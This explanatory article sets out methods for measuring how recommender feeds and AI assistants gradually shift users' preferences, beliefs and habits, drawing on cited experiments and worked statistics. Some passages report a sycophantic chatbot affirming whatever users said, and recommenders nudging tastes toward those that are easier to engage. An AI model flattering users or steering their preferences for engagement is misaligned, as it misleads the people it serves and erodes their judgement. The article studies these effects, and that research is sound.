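# Measuring slow drift in user preferences, beliefs and habits caused by AI systems

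## What slow drift is, and the comparison that defines it

A recommender system is software that picks which posts, videos, songs or products a person sees next. An AI assistant is a chatbot, such as ChatGPT, that answers questions and holds conversations. People use both in short episodes, such as scrolling a feed or asking about a work problem, and regular users have hundreds of them a year. Drift is gradual change in a person's preferences, beliefs or habits over many of these episodes. People change over months anyway, so the hard part of studying drift is working out how much of a change the system caused and how much would have happened without it.

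*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on X in the summer of 2023. The researchers paid active American users to stay for about seven weeks on one of two randomly assigned feeds, and nearly 5,000 people finished. The chronological feed showed posts from the accounts a user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed reordered those posts and mixed in others. Any one session on the algorithmic feed would have looked fairly ordinary. Of the first 100 posts, about 17 were conservative, against 15 on the chronological feed, 52 came from entertainment accounts, against 42, and 11 came from news organisations, against 27. People who moved to the algorithmic feed were less likely to cut back on X than those who stayed on the chronological one. But at the end, about 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump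 unacceptable, against 20% of those who stayed, and they were 7 points less likely to think well of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week experiment in which people discussed personal dilemmas with a chatbot twelve times. One version of the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning it affirmed whatever view the user brought. Session after session, its users found the conversations more helpful than users of a neutral version did, and felt better afterwards. Over the same weeks, they reported slightly less satisfaction with their interactions with other people than the neutral group did (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent no less time with others. The researchers preregistered the satisfaction measure as exploratory and chose topics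 where agreement could do damage (ending a friendship, neglecting sleep), so the result needs repeating on more ordinary conversations.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a similar puzzle, Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who wears a device with 1,001 settings. Each week he is offered $10,000 to turn it up one notch, and he may never turn it back down. Each notch adds a negligible amount of pain, so every offer looks good, but in the end he would gladly return all the money to go back to zero. Similarly, a user who would approve every session with an AI system can still object to the total change. Whether that change is bad for the user is a separate judgement from measuring it.

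Drift can happen without anyone intending it. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025) analyse a mathematical model in which the recommender's algorithm treats users' tastes as fixed, although those tastes move towards whatever it shows them. Under some conditions the algorithm still learns what people like, but it can polarise them when it relies heavily on what has already worked and tries little that is new. The model does not show how large the drift is on any real platform.

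### Preferences, beliefs and habits

A preference is a comparison in which a person ranks one option above another. Researchers disagree about whether to look for it in people's choices or in their minds. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy most economists did not follow him that far. If a preference is whatever a person picks, then a feed changes people's preferences as soon as it drops most of its news posts. For studying drift, it is more useful to treat a preference as a ranking in the person's head. To measure that, researchers have to ask for the ranking or offer everyone the same options and watch what they choose.

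The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a belief as the attitude of taking something to be the case. Beliefs can be true or false, so the evidence for a changed belief is a changed answer to a question of fact. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) measured both beliefs and preferences in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people how supportive and how judgemental a chatbot would be, which are beliefs, and whom they would rather confide in, which is a preference. After five minutes with a chatbot, people who had first wanted a human rated the AI's support as highly as people who had first wanted an AI had rated it before the conversation. They also became more likely to pick an AI next time than similar people whom the researchers had paired with a human. Such a person may still want a good listener and have changed their mind only about who is one. A researcher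 who recorded only the choice could not distinguish this from a change in what the person values.

A habit is a learned link between a cue and an action. *Investigating the relation between positive affective responses and exercise instigation habits*, a field study of exercise, uses a standard definition from psychology, in which meeting the cue triggers an impulse to act and the action follows without thought or deliberate remembering. The same paper separates the habit of starting from the habit of carrying on. For a feed, that would be the difference between reaching for the app while waiting in a queue and scrolling to the next post. Counting how often people do something cannot establish either habit, because frequent behaviour is not necessarily habitual, as *Creatures of habit*, a paper on changing clinicians' behaviour, points out. A lawyer who opens an assistant thirty times a day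 to check contracts may be making a decision each time. Evidence of a habit has to show that the cue triggers the action without a decision.

### Induced shift and natural shift

Take any outcome Y, say a score from 0 to 100 for interest in politics. For each person, imagine two versions of the same stretch of life up to time t: one with exposure to the system, meaning some amount and kind of its output over some period, and one without. The induced shift at time t is the average outcome with exposure, minus the average outcome the same people would have had without it:

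D(t) = average of Y(t) with exposure − average of Y(t) without exposure

The natural shift is how far those people's average would have moved from its starting point by time t without the system. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) draw the same distinction for recommenders in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*. Each person lives either with the system or without it, so researchers have to estimate the counterfactual.

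Comparing people with their own past can mix a system's effect with changes that would have happened anyway. In an invented example, 1,000 people join a feed in January with an average interest score of 50, and in June they average 62. Without the feed, their average would still have risen by 3 points in the ordinary course of things and by another 5 because of an election campaign.

| | January | June | Change |
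|---|---|---|---|
| With the feed (observed) | 50 | 62 | +12 |
| Same people without the feed (never observed) | 50 | 58 | +8 |
| Induced shift | | 4 | |

The before-and-after difference is 12 points, of which the feed caused 4. The other 8 are natural shift, since they would have come anyway. The election is still worth listing separately, because an event that reaches everybody at once can look exactly like the effect of a product that launched the same month. The before-and-after difference can also understate the feed's effect. If interest would have fallen by 4 points after the vote and the feed held it steady at 50, the difference is zero while the induced shift is again 4.

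Events and systems can also act together. A feed may push campaign coverage at people who would otherwise have ignored the campaign. The definition counts their extra interest as part of the induced shift, even though the election set it off, because the election takes place in both versions of their lives. A more serious limit is that D(t) is an average. If a feed moves half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, the induced shift is zero. A researcher who suspects polarisation needs a different outcome, such as distance from the middle of the scale.

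A before-and-after comparison can misstate how much an AI changes people. Working with OpenAI, Shi and colleagues had people talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days, randomly assigning them to personal topics, non-personal topics or a free choice of topic. Among the 981 people they analysed, the share choosing an AI to talk to about personal issues rose by 6.5 points, from 25.4% to 31.9%. It rose by 11.6 points among people assigned personal topics and by 9.5 among those free to choose, but fell by 1.2 among those assigned non-personal topics. Compared with non-personal conversations, personal ones therefore raised the share by about 13 points, twice the overall before-and-after change.

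That estimate also has a weakness, because the groups differed from the start. On the first day, 31.6% of the personal group already chose an AI, against 20.2% of the non-personal group, a wider gap than chance usually produces between groups of roughly 330. The difference between the groups held up after the researchers adjusted for people's first answers. But they had excluded more than half of the 2,539 people they enrolled, many for missing tasks or surveys, and excluding that many people can undo some of the balance that random assignment provides.

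### How researchers estimate it

Nobody can live through the same period both with and without the system, so researchers use other people to estimate the outcome they can't observe. Random assignment uses chance alone to decide who gets the exposure, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. The control group gets the comparison condition, and its average in June is the estimate of where the exposed people would have been without the system.

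People do not always do what a study assigns them to do. In the X experiment, about 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time. The intention-to-treat effect is the difference between the groups as assigned, whether or not people complied. If a feed moves the people who use it by 5 points and only 80% of the assigned group use it, the intention-to-treat effect is 4 points. Dropping the other 20% would bring back the kind of difference between groups that random assignment removed, because people who follow instructions differ from people who don't.

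To compare outcomes measured on different scales, researchers divide each effect by the outcome's standard deviation (SD), a measure of how much it varies between people. In Gauthier and colleagues' study, moving to the algorithmic feed shifted a combined index of political attitudes by 0.12 SD in the conservative direction. If the scores follow a bell curve, that moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 55th percentile. Ibrahim and colleagues found a 0.20 SD drop in social satisfaction.

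A 95% confidence interval is a range built by a method that would capture the true effect in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. For the political index, the interval ran from 0.04 to 0.21 SD. This excludes zero, but the data are about as compatible with a trivial shift as with one nearly twice the estimate.

### What "without exposure" means

The comparison depends on what "without exposure" means, and researchers have used the phrase for quite different conditions. The most obvious is using no system at all. That comparison gives the total effect of use, including the effect of whatever people do with the time instead, but it is harder to set up than it sounds. Ibrahim and colleagues had a group with no chatbot, which filled in only the first and last surveys. A gap between that group and the chatbot users would combine the effect of the chatbot with the effect of writing about one's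 dilemmas twelve times. Their headline results use the neutral chatbot as the comparison instead, which isolates the effect of affirmation. As a result, the satisfaction scores of 5.51 and 5.70 don't show how satisfied people would be if they had used no chatbot.

A company deciding on a release will often care more about how it compares with the previous version. It can keep a holdout, a randomly chosen group that stays off the new feature after everyone else receives it, and compare the two groups. Any effect the two versions share cancels out in this comparison. In *Tailored to you* (2026), researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people seek advice from language models every day for five days. Some models were personalised using the person's earlier conversations or survey answers, and others were not. Several of the changes over the five days came mainly from repeated exposure, whether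 or not the model was personalised, so a test of personalisation alone would put those changes near zero. But everyone in the study used a model, so the changes over the five days are before-and-after differences, which may include changes that would have happened without the models.

A chronological feed, as in the X experiment, keeps the platform and the followed accounts but removes the ranking and the added posts. The effect of switching feeds depended on which feed people started with. For people already on the algorithmic feed, switching to the chronological one moved the political index by 0.02 SD, which is indistinguishable from no effect. Gauthier and colleagues trace part of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the algorithm were more likely to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in their chronological feeds. By the end, the share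 of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people moved onto the algorithm than for people who had stayed off it. The two starting groups may also have differed in ways the survey missed, since only 24% had been using the chronological feed, which they had to actively choose. But if the explanation through followed accounts is even partly right, taking the algorithm away from long-standing users measures the effect of removal, which can be close to zero even when the induced shift since they first used it is not.

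The remaining option is a feed of random items. Carroll and colleagues use one to approximate having no recommender, so far only with simulated users.

### The order of decisions

Suppose a researcher suspects that people who take personal troubles to an AI assistant stop taking them to friends. The researcher first chooses an outcome, which could be a preference for whom to ask, a belief that friends will judge, or a habit of opening the assistant when upset. Each needs its own measure. The next choice is the comparison, which could be no assistant or one that suggests calling a friend. It makes sense to pick a design only after these two choices, because the comparison determines what would have to be randomized and whether anyone can randomize it when most of the people of interest already use the product. The sample size then depends on the design and the smallest shift worth detecting,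 and effects of 0.1 or 0.2 SD require hundreds or thousands of people in each group. Finally, the researcher considers which data to use, such as survey answers, app logs or conversation histories, and who controls them.

Researchers often start with a dataset that a platform has offered, instead of first deciding what to measure and what to compare it with. They are then limited to the outcomes in the logs, usually clicks and minutes spent, and to the comparison the logs allow, usually with the same users a few months earlier.

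## Why session metrics and short tests miss drift

Companies usually judge a change to a feed or an assistant with an A/B test, in which they randomly assign users to the changed or current version and compare clicks, time spent or ratings. Most of these tests are short. According to *A Dirty Dozen* (Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues, 2017), a paper on misread experiments at Microsoft, the advice for the search engine Bing is to run a test for one week on at least 10% of American users when a change affects most of them.

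A short test that tracks session metrics works well for measuring whether people click on a new button. But it can miss drift for several separate reasons, and fixing one doesn't fix the others. For example, a company that extends its test to a year will still miss a change in beliefs if it records only clicks.

### Scores that change with the user

Suppose a feed slowly changes what someone likes and then shows them more of it. They will go on enjoying the feed. Carroll and colleagues put this into symbols. They describe a user's preferences at time t as a list of weights, u(t), and an item as a list of features, x(t). The user's engagement with the item is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and added up:

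engagement(t) = u(t) · x(t)

Session metrics can miss drift because they measure how well each item matches the user's preferences at the time. In a hypothetical example, a user in January gives local news a weight of 0.8 and celebrity gossip a weight of 0.2. Her feed shows her a news story, and engagement is 0.8. By December, a year of gossip has reversed the weights, and the feed now shows her gossip. Engagement is still 0.8, so comparing the two months' engagement would not reveal that her preferences had changed.

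Carroll and colleagues propose scoring the same items twice, once with the user's actual weights and once with the weights she would have had under a change that the researchers regard as safe, such as the natural shift in her preferences without the feed. If her weight for gossip is 0.8 at the end of the year but would have been 0.3 without the feed, a gossip item scores 0.8 the first time and 0.3 the second. The gap of 0.5 is a measure of the drift. Researchers have to estimate the second set of weights with a model.

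Drift can also raise engagement. Some tastes are easier to satisfy, because more content exists for them or because strong tastes produce more engagement than mild ones. A system that learns to maximise long-term engagement therefore gains by moving users towards those tastes. In Carroll and colleagues' simulations, even a recommender that considered only the next choice pushed users' preferences towards a single point, though less strongly than one that planned ahead. The simulated users follow rules taken from earlier work, so the simulations show that the effect can happen but don't estimate its size on a real platform.

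Ratings have the same weakness, as with the sycophantic chatbot in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment, and users sometimes rate risky conversations above ordinary ones. Engagement metrics do capture one kind of drift, a change in how much people use the product or what they click. A company could find this change in its logs if it compared the right groups for long enough.

### What both groups have in common

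An A/B test, like a holdout, cancels out whatever its two groups share. That removes the effect of outside events, such as a holiday or a competitor's launch, but also any effect that both versions of the product have. Suppose a year on the current feed moves some attitude by 0.50 SD compared with no feed, and a year on the new version moves it by 0.52 SD. The test will show only the 0.02 SD difference, however many users it includes, because everyone in it uses the feed.

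Testing product changes one at a time can also miss drift that adds up across them. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, a presentation on a nine-year experiment, Collis notes that platforms such as Facebook run thousands of A/B tests every day. If a company makes 200 changes in a year and each adds 0.002 SD of drift, each will look harmless, but together they add 0.4 SD. According to Collis, platforms keep a holdout to measure the combined long-term effect of many changes.

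A test that compares two versions of a system misses the drift that both cause, and it misses more when the versions are similar. Comparing an algorithmic feed with a chronological one, as researchers did on X, misses less than comparing personalised with unpersonalised models, as researchers did at Google DeepMind.

Most people in these tests have also used the product for years. If its influence on them has already levelled off, a new version that pushes in the same direction will have little further effect. Taking the product away is more informative, but the old influence takes time to fade, and some of it may remain, such as the accounts that X users followed while using the algorithmic feed.

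### Effects that come late and effects that wear off

One of the best-documented cases of slow change in users comes from Google's search advertising team. People who see poor ads become less inclined to click on ads in general, which the team calls ads blindness, and people who see good ones become more inclined. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015), Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang note that these changes take months, while a typical A/B test lasts a few days. Their own studies usually ran for about three months. The related paper, *Focus on the Long-Term*, attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, meaning how relevant the ads were and how good the pages they linked to were.

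Showing more ads has an immediate effect on clicks, and the slow change in users is often much smaller. The immediate effect also varies with the season and with other updates to the system, and those variations can hide the slow change. Hohnhold and colleagues found it "basically impossible" to remove them with a statistical model, so they designed a different kind of experiment. It showed strong slow effects on smartphones, and Google cut the number of ads on its mobile pages by about half over two years, although short tests might have supported showing more.

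A short test can get even the direction of an effect wrong. Meta's analysts describe an experiment (*Analytics at Meta*, 2023) in which Facebook sent some users only a few, highly relevant notifications. Those users visited less at first. The analysts suspected that people who were happier with the product would eventually use it more, so they kept the experiment going for a year. Usage gradually recovered and ended higher than it would have been with the usual notifications. Anyone who had stopped the test after a few weeks would have concluded that fewer notifications mean less use. This is the company's own account of one experiment, and more use of Facebook may or may not be good for the people using it.

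Other effects start strong and disappear. Microsoft ran a four-week test of a prompt that asked users of its Edge browser to add a favourite site to their new-tab page. Clicks on those sites rose by 2.07%, but the whole gain came from the visit on which people saw the prompt, and the experimenters found no detectable difference on later visits. *A Dirty Dozen* calls this a novelty effect. Novelty can hide drift in the opposite direction. If a chatbot's novelty adds 0.05 SD to people's satisfaction with their social lives while heavy use subtracts 0.01 SD a week, a test that ends at week five, before the novelty fades, will show no change.

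Running every test for a year would not solve all of this. Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues warn in *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* that long tests have their own biases. Over months, people delete the browser cookies that identify them and unhappy users leave, so the remaining users no longer represent the original group.

### How many people a short test needs

Even with the right outcome and the right comparison, a short test has to detect a very small number. The standard sample-size formula shows how small effects translate into people. It depends on power, the probability that a test will find an effect that really exists. For two groups of equal size, 80% power and a two-sided test at the 5% level, the formula is:

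n per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

d is the effect in SD units. The 1.96 is how many standard errors an estimate must lie from zero to count as significant, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed for 80% of estimates to pass that threshold. The 2 accounts for random error in both groups. Since d is squared, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people.

Suppose someone has ten conversations a week with an assistant, and each one moves a belief by 0.001 SD, for a total of 0.01 SD a week. These rates are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. For comparison, the 0.12 SD shift on X would be about 0.017 SD a week if it had built up evenly over seven weeks.

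Weekly shifts of 0.01 SD could combine in two simple ways. They could add up, producing 0.52 SD after a year. Or the accumulated influence could fade by 10% a week while new conversations add to it. It would then rise quickly at first and level off near 0.1 SD, where the amount that fades each week equals the 0.01 SD added.

| Length of test | Drift if nothing fades | People per group | Drift if 10% fades each week | People per group |
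|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conversation | 0.001 SD | 15.7 million | 0.001 SD | 15.7 million |
| Two weeks | 0.020 SD | 39,200 | 0.019 SD | 43,400 |
| Half a year | 0.26 SD | 232 | 0.094 SD | 1,790 |
| One year | 0.52 SD | 58 | 0.100 SD | 1,580 |

At the full 0.1 SD, the formula gives about 1,570 people per group. If influence accumulates without fading, a year-long study with 58 people in each group could detect influence that a test of a single conversation would need about 31 million people to detect. If influence fades, a two-week test still needs about 27 times as many people as a year-long study.

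The two-week row also shows why a short test can't forecast the result of a long one. Drift after two weeks is about 0.02 SD whether or not the influence fades. Telling the two cases apart at that point would require detecting a difference of 0.001 SD, which again takes millions of people.

With the same numbers, earlier exposure hides drift in long-standing users whose beliefs have settled at the 0.1 SD ceiling. If a company tests a version that influences beliefs 10% more strongly, the ceiling moves from 0.10 to 0.11 SD, and detecting that difference takes about 157,000 people per group. If researchers instead ask half of these users to stop using the system, those who stop will still have 81% of the influence two weeks later, and the gap between the groups will be 0.019 SD. After about seven weeks, half of the influence will be gone, and the study will need about 5,800 people per group.

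A large platform can easily put 40,000 people in each group. But it mostly collects clicks, since asking that many people what they believe is expensive, and a manager who saw a difference of 0.02 SD might well dismiss it. Independent researchers usually have hundreds or a few thousand participants, so the numbers in the table matter much more for them.

When a test is too small, people often read its result as "no effect". In an example from *A Dirty Dozen*, page views per user on Microsoft's news site MSN.com rose by 0.5%, which the company would consider a meaningful gain, but the rise wasn't statistically significant. The test could reliably detect only changes of 7.8% or more. Detecting a 0.5% change would have taken more than 240 times as many users.

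Small tests that do detect drift can greatly overestimate it. With 500 people per group, an estimate has to exceed about 0.12 SD to be statistically significant. If the true drift is 0.02 SD, every significant estimate will be at least six times too large. A striking result from a small, short study is therefore weak evidence about the size of the shift, unless the true effect is large.

### Whether small shifts add up

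The year-long figures depend on each conversation leaving something for the next one to add to. Psychologists disagree about how often that happens.

The best-known argument that small effects can add up comes from a 1985 paper by the psychologist Robert Abelson, which Funder and Ozer (2019) retell in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*. Abelson calculated that a major-league baseball player's batting skill explains only about 0.3% of the variance in whether he gets a hit on a single turn at bat, a correlation of 0.056. But a typical player bats about 550 times a season, and over that many turns the difference between a good hitter and a poor one can decide whether a team reaches the playoffs. If the turns are otherwise independent, the correlation between skill and the season's average is about 0.8. Funder and Ozer apply the same reasoning to a student whose agreeableness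 makes each social encounter slightly more likely to go well. At 20 encounters a day, she reaches 550 in less than a month. Götz, Gosling and Rentfrow make a similar argument in *Small Effects*.

The baseball example supports less than it seems to. The batter's skill stays the same all season while hits accumulate, and each hit stays on the record. A belief drifts only if the person carries the change from one conversation into the next, and the effect of a chatbot's nudge on Monday may be gone by Friday.

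Some effects accumulate. A user's spending adds up, and a user who follows an account keeps seeing its posts until they unfollow it. Funder and Ozer point out that effects that reset can also have lasting consequences. They imagine a worker who comes home drained every evening and is slightly more likely to quarrel with her spouse. She recovers overnight, but two years of slightly more frequent quarrels can still damage the marriage. Similarly, an evening with a chatbot might have no lasting effect on how much someone wants company, but if they call their friends less often as a result, the friendships may gradually weaken.

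Funder and Ozer list reasons why effects may fail to accumulate, and Anvari, Kievit and colleagues focus on those reasons in *Not all effects are indispensable*. People habituate, so a tenth alarming post has less effect than the first. They push back when they notice someone trying to influence them. Some things, such as mood, tend to return to a set point. The rest of a person's life, including friends and other media, may also counteract the influence of a feed or an assistant. Anvari and colleagues also list amplifying processes, such as people passing an influence on to their friends, and don't conclude that small effects are unimportant. They ask anyone who claims that effects accumulate to state which processes they expect to be stronger and why.

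Primbs, Pennington and colleagues are more sceptical in their reply to Götz and colleagues, *Are Small Effects the Indispensable Foundation for a Cumulative Psychological Science?* They point out that implicit bias researchers have long claimed that tiny effects add up across many encounters but have not produced evidence of this. They also warn that in large datasets almost everything correlates with everything else, in some fields perhaps as strongly as 0.10. That corresponds to about 0.2 SD, twice the ceiling in the fading example, so a survey difference of that size between heavy and light users is not enough to show drift.

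*Effects May Both Increase or Decrease in the Long Term* goes further and argues that long-term effects can be smaller than single-occasion ones even when nobody habituates. Effects may fail to accumulate partly because they are measured in standard deviations (SD), which depend on how much people differ. Suppose a chatbot improves people's mood by 0.05 SD on each day they use it, and a researcher averages mood over 100 days. If one day's mood had nothing to do with the next, averaging would cut the spread between people to a tenth, and the effect would grow to 0.5 SD. But some people are more cheerful than others all year. If such lasting differences make up 30% of the variance in daily mood, averaging leaves more than half of the spread, and the effect reaches only about 0.09 SD. And if the spread between people doubles over a year as their lives diverge, a shift that hasn't faded will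 be half as large in SD units.

Sceptics are right that a weekly effect shouldn't be multiplied by 52, because effects fade. But some drift remains while use continues. In the worked example, accounting for fading reduces the estimate from 0.52 SD to 0.1 SD, which still moves the average person from the 50th to about the 54th percentile.

Measuring the same randomly assigned groups several times would show whether the influence on a given outcome lasts or fades. In the worked example, the predicted effect at half a year is 0.26 SD if the influence lasts and 0.09 SD if it fades. With 2,000 new users in each group, the 95% confidence interval would be about 0.06 SD either side of the estimate, which is narrow enough to tell the two apart. The seven-week X experiment was too short for this. At seven weeks the predictions are 0.07 and 0.05 SD, and separating them would take nearly 50,000 people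 per group. Researchers should also keep measuring after exposure stops, because a lasting effect will stay the same size, while a fading one will halve in about seven weeks at the rate assumed here.

Google's experiments on ad clicks come closest to this. Hohnhold and colleagues tracked users through ten changes to the number and ranking of ads, and each time users' willingness to click approached a new level along an exponential curve, as in the fading example. This is good evidence that one habit levels off, and that the level it reaches can matter enough to change a product. But the curves are averages over large groups of people clicking on ads, so beliefs and preferences may behave differently. To find out, researchers would have to ask people the same questions repeatedly for months and compare their answers with those of a control group that has never used the system.

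## Choosing measures of preferences, beliefs and habits

Asking people the same questions for months is useful only if their answers keep meaning the same thing. Any measure of preferences, beliefs or habits can mislead, and some of the errors look just like drift.

### Beliefs

Researchers usually measure beliefs and opinions by asking an identically worded survey question before and after exposure. *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?* describes an experiment that did this for opinions on whether people are born gay or choose to be. Participants placed themselves on an 11-point scale, searched for information, and answered again. Those whose results favoured "born" moved 1.02 points towards that view, and those whose results favoured "choose" moved 0.86 points the other way. The control group moved 0.15 points towards "born", so the shifts relative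 to that group were 0.87 and 1.01 points.

Subtracting the control group's change removes the effect that answering twice has on everyone. But people who see slanted results and are asked the same question again a few minutes later may guess what the researchers expect and answer accordingly. Psychologists call this a demand effect, and a control group doesn't remove it.

Experiments on autocomplete show some ways to reduce the risk that participants guess a study's purpose and adjust their answers. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had a writing assistant that suggested text arguing for one side as they typed. The researchers waited until some time after the writing task to ask participants for their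 own opinions. Among those whose assistant favoured social media, 45% said it was good for society, against 35% of those who wrote alone, a shift of 0.22 SD on the full answer scale. When asked what they thought the study was about, only about 14% of participants mentioned the assistant's effect on opinions.

Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues disguised the purpose further in two later experiments with 2,582 people, which Dolan (2026) describes in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In one, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and the final survey hid the question about testing among distractor questions on unrelated topics. On a five-point scale, people with a biased assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than people who wrote alone. In the other experiment, the researchers asked for opinions weeks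 before the writing task, so participants had less reason to connect the two. Opinions then shifted among people with the assistant but not in the control group.

In a long study, it gets harder to disguise which questions matter, because someone who is asked about immigration every month will eventually guess. Researchers can make this less likely by asking each person about a random selection of topics each time. They shouldn't rely on asking people whether an AI has influenced them. In Williams-Ceci's experiments, most people completely disagreed that the assistant had affected their thinking, and in Jakesch and colleagues' study, no more than about a third thought it had inspired or changed their argument.

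### Preferences

The simplest measure of a preference is a stated rating, such as how much someone enjoys reading the news on a scale from 1 to 10. Ratings have no consequences for the people who give them, so people can choose the answer that sounds best. Ratings of an AI system are even harder to interpret. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, people in a recent study trusted flattering models more than other models and often called them "objective" or "fair". If a user's rating of an assistant rises over a year, the user's taste may have changed, the answers may have improved, or the assistant may have become more agreeable.

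Paid choices give people a reason to answer carefully. A researcher offers a list of choices between a month's newspaper subscription and various sums of money, then picks one choice at random and carries it out. Any of the choices might count, so people do best by picking what they want each time. Suppose the sum at which people give up the subscription falls from $12 to $7 over a year with an AI assistant and stays at $12 in the control group. This drop is better evidence that they value the subscription less than a fall in their ratings would be. But they may care about news as much as ever and now get it free from the assistant.

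In a fixed comparison task, everyone chooses among the same options at every measurement, outside the product. For example, participants might see the same 20 pairs of headlines and pick the one they would rather read from each pair. Using the same options avoids a problem with inferring preferences from clicks, which also depend on what the feed offered.

People's answers may change as they get used to a task, though. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether groups of 12 faces were more sad or more happy. They did this 150 times as a baseline before interacting with a biased AI. At first they leaned slightly towards one answer (52% of trials), but the lean disappeared over the remaining baseline trials (49%). A researcher who used only the first few dozen trials as the baseline would have mistaken the effect of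 practice for a shift caused by the AI. The same problem applies to measuring preferences.

### Habits and reliance

Psychologists often measure habits with automaticity scales. One of these, the Self-Report Behavioural Automaticity Index, has four statements about an action, including that the person does it without thinking and starts before realising it. People have to report on something they barely notice, so they may guess from how often they do it, which confuses frequency with habit. Researchers can check the scale by changing the cue for the action. If the cue is an app's icon on the home screen, they can ask a random half of participants to hide the icon in a folder. If the scale works, hiding the icon should reduce use more among people with high scores than among people with low ones.

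Usage logs don't depend on people's memory, as self-reports do. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, compared people's accounts of their chatbot use with the chat records. Of 37 people who said they hadn't used the chatbot, 6 were wrong, even though they were describing only the previous quarter of an hour. But logs miss use on other devices and accounts, and they don't show whether someone who uses an assistant forty times a week does so to save time or because they can no longer do the work alone.

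Researchers can find this out with a removal test, in which they take the tool away and give people a task. Grace Liu of Carnegie Mellon University and colleagues ran three such experiments with 1,222 people in total. They randomly assigned participants to solve problems alone or with GPT-5 in a sidebar. They had given the chatbot each problem and its solution, so a participant could type "answer?" and get the solution. Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone got three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and neither skipping nor wrong answers affected their pay, so the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

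| Experiment | People analysed | Solved alone (AI group / control) | Skipped (AI group / control) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, with a pretest | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The researchers point out a flaw in their first experiment. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass by copying answers. This removed 43 of 163 people from the control group and only 6 of 191 from the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with unaided problems at the start. They excluded about 12% of each group, and the gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6.

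The evidence that people solve fewer problems is fairly good, with effects of 0.20 SD in the largest experiment and 0.42 SD in the reading experiment. The evidence on persistence is weaker, because the difference in skipping was not statistically significant in the largest experiment (p = 0.24) and the clearest result comes from the smallest experiment.

Liu and colleagues suggest that the effect on skipping is concentrated among the 61% of AI users in the second experiment who said they mainly asked for answers. They solved 65% of the final problems and skipped 13%, while those who said they asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so the groups may have differed from the start. Those who said they had ignored it solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group. Ignoring a chatbot can't have made them better at fractions, so they were probably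 better to begin with, and the people who asked for answers may have been worse.

These experiments also can't separate lost ability from missed practice, because the control group had just worked through up to 12 problems by hand. A third group that spent the same ten minutes on something unrelated would show how much of the gap comes from practice. The test came immediately after the sidebar was removed, so the experiments don't show whether the effect lasts until the next day.

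Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, ran a removal test three times over a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with an image, were real or fake. They then discussed the same items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, and finally judged new items without the chatbot. The researchers recruited 105 people and analysed 67, after 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks.

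Accuracy rose by about 21 percentage points when people used the chatbot. When they judged new items alone just afterwards, accuracy was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, almost entirely because they did worse on fake items. Each session also opened with an unaided test, two weeks after people had last used the chatbot. Accuracy on that test fell by 6.8 points, with a confidence interval from a 15.3-point fall to a 1.7-point rise. The opening test is more relevant for measuring drift, because tiredness or short-term reliance may have lowered scores on the later one.

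The study also had no control group doing the same sessions without the chatbot, which would have shown whether people were simply trying less hard by the third 40-minute session. The study is a good template for a removal test but weak evidence that chatbots erode the skill.

### Whether the answers still mean the same thing

A measure has measurement invariance if it captures the same thing in the same way across groups and over time. *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* describes a case without it. Students worked alone, with ChatGPT, or with ChatGPT and a reflection step, then rated how much different causes explained their results. One cause was AI advice. That item means little to a student who had no AI, so the researchers compared the overall score only between the two ChatGPT groups.

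Less obvious failures can look like drift. Suppose a survey measures satisfaction with social life using the average of five items, one of which is "I have someone to talk to at any hour". After six months with a companion chatbot, people rate this item a full point higher, because they now count the chatbot, and rate the other four as before. The average rises by 0.2 points although their satisfaction with other people hasn't changed. To check for this, researchers model each item separately:

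answer to item i = aᵢ + bᵢ × satisfaction + error

Here aᵢ is how high people tend to score on item i regardless of their satisfaction, and bᵢ is how strongly the item reflects satisfaction. Comparing averages between two groups or two dates is fair only if a and b are the same in both. In the example, a would rise for one item among chatbot users, and the researcher could drop that item or let a differ for it.

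This check can't detect a change that affects all the items together. One such change is response shift, in which people change the standard by which they rate themselves. Someone who writes every email unaided in January might rate their independence at 7 out of 10. By June they might draft half their emails with an assistant, consider that normal, and still rate their independence at 7.

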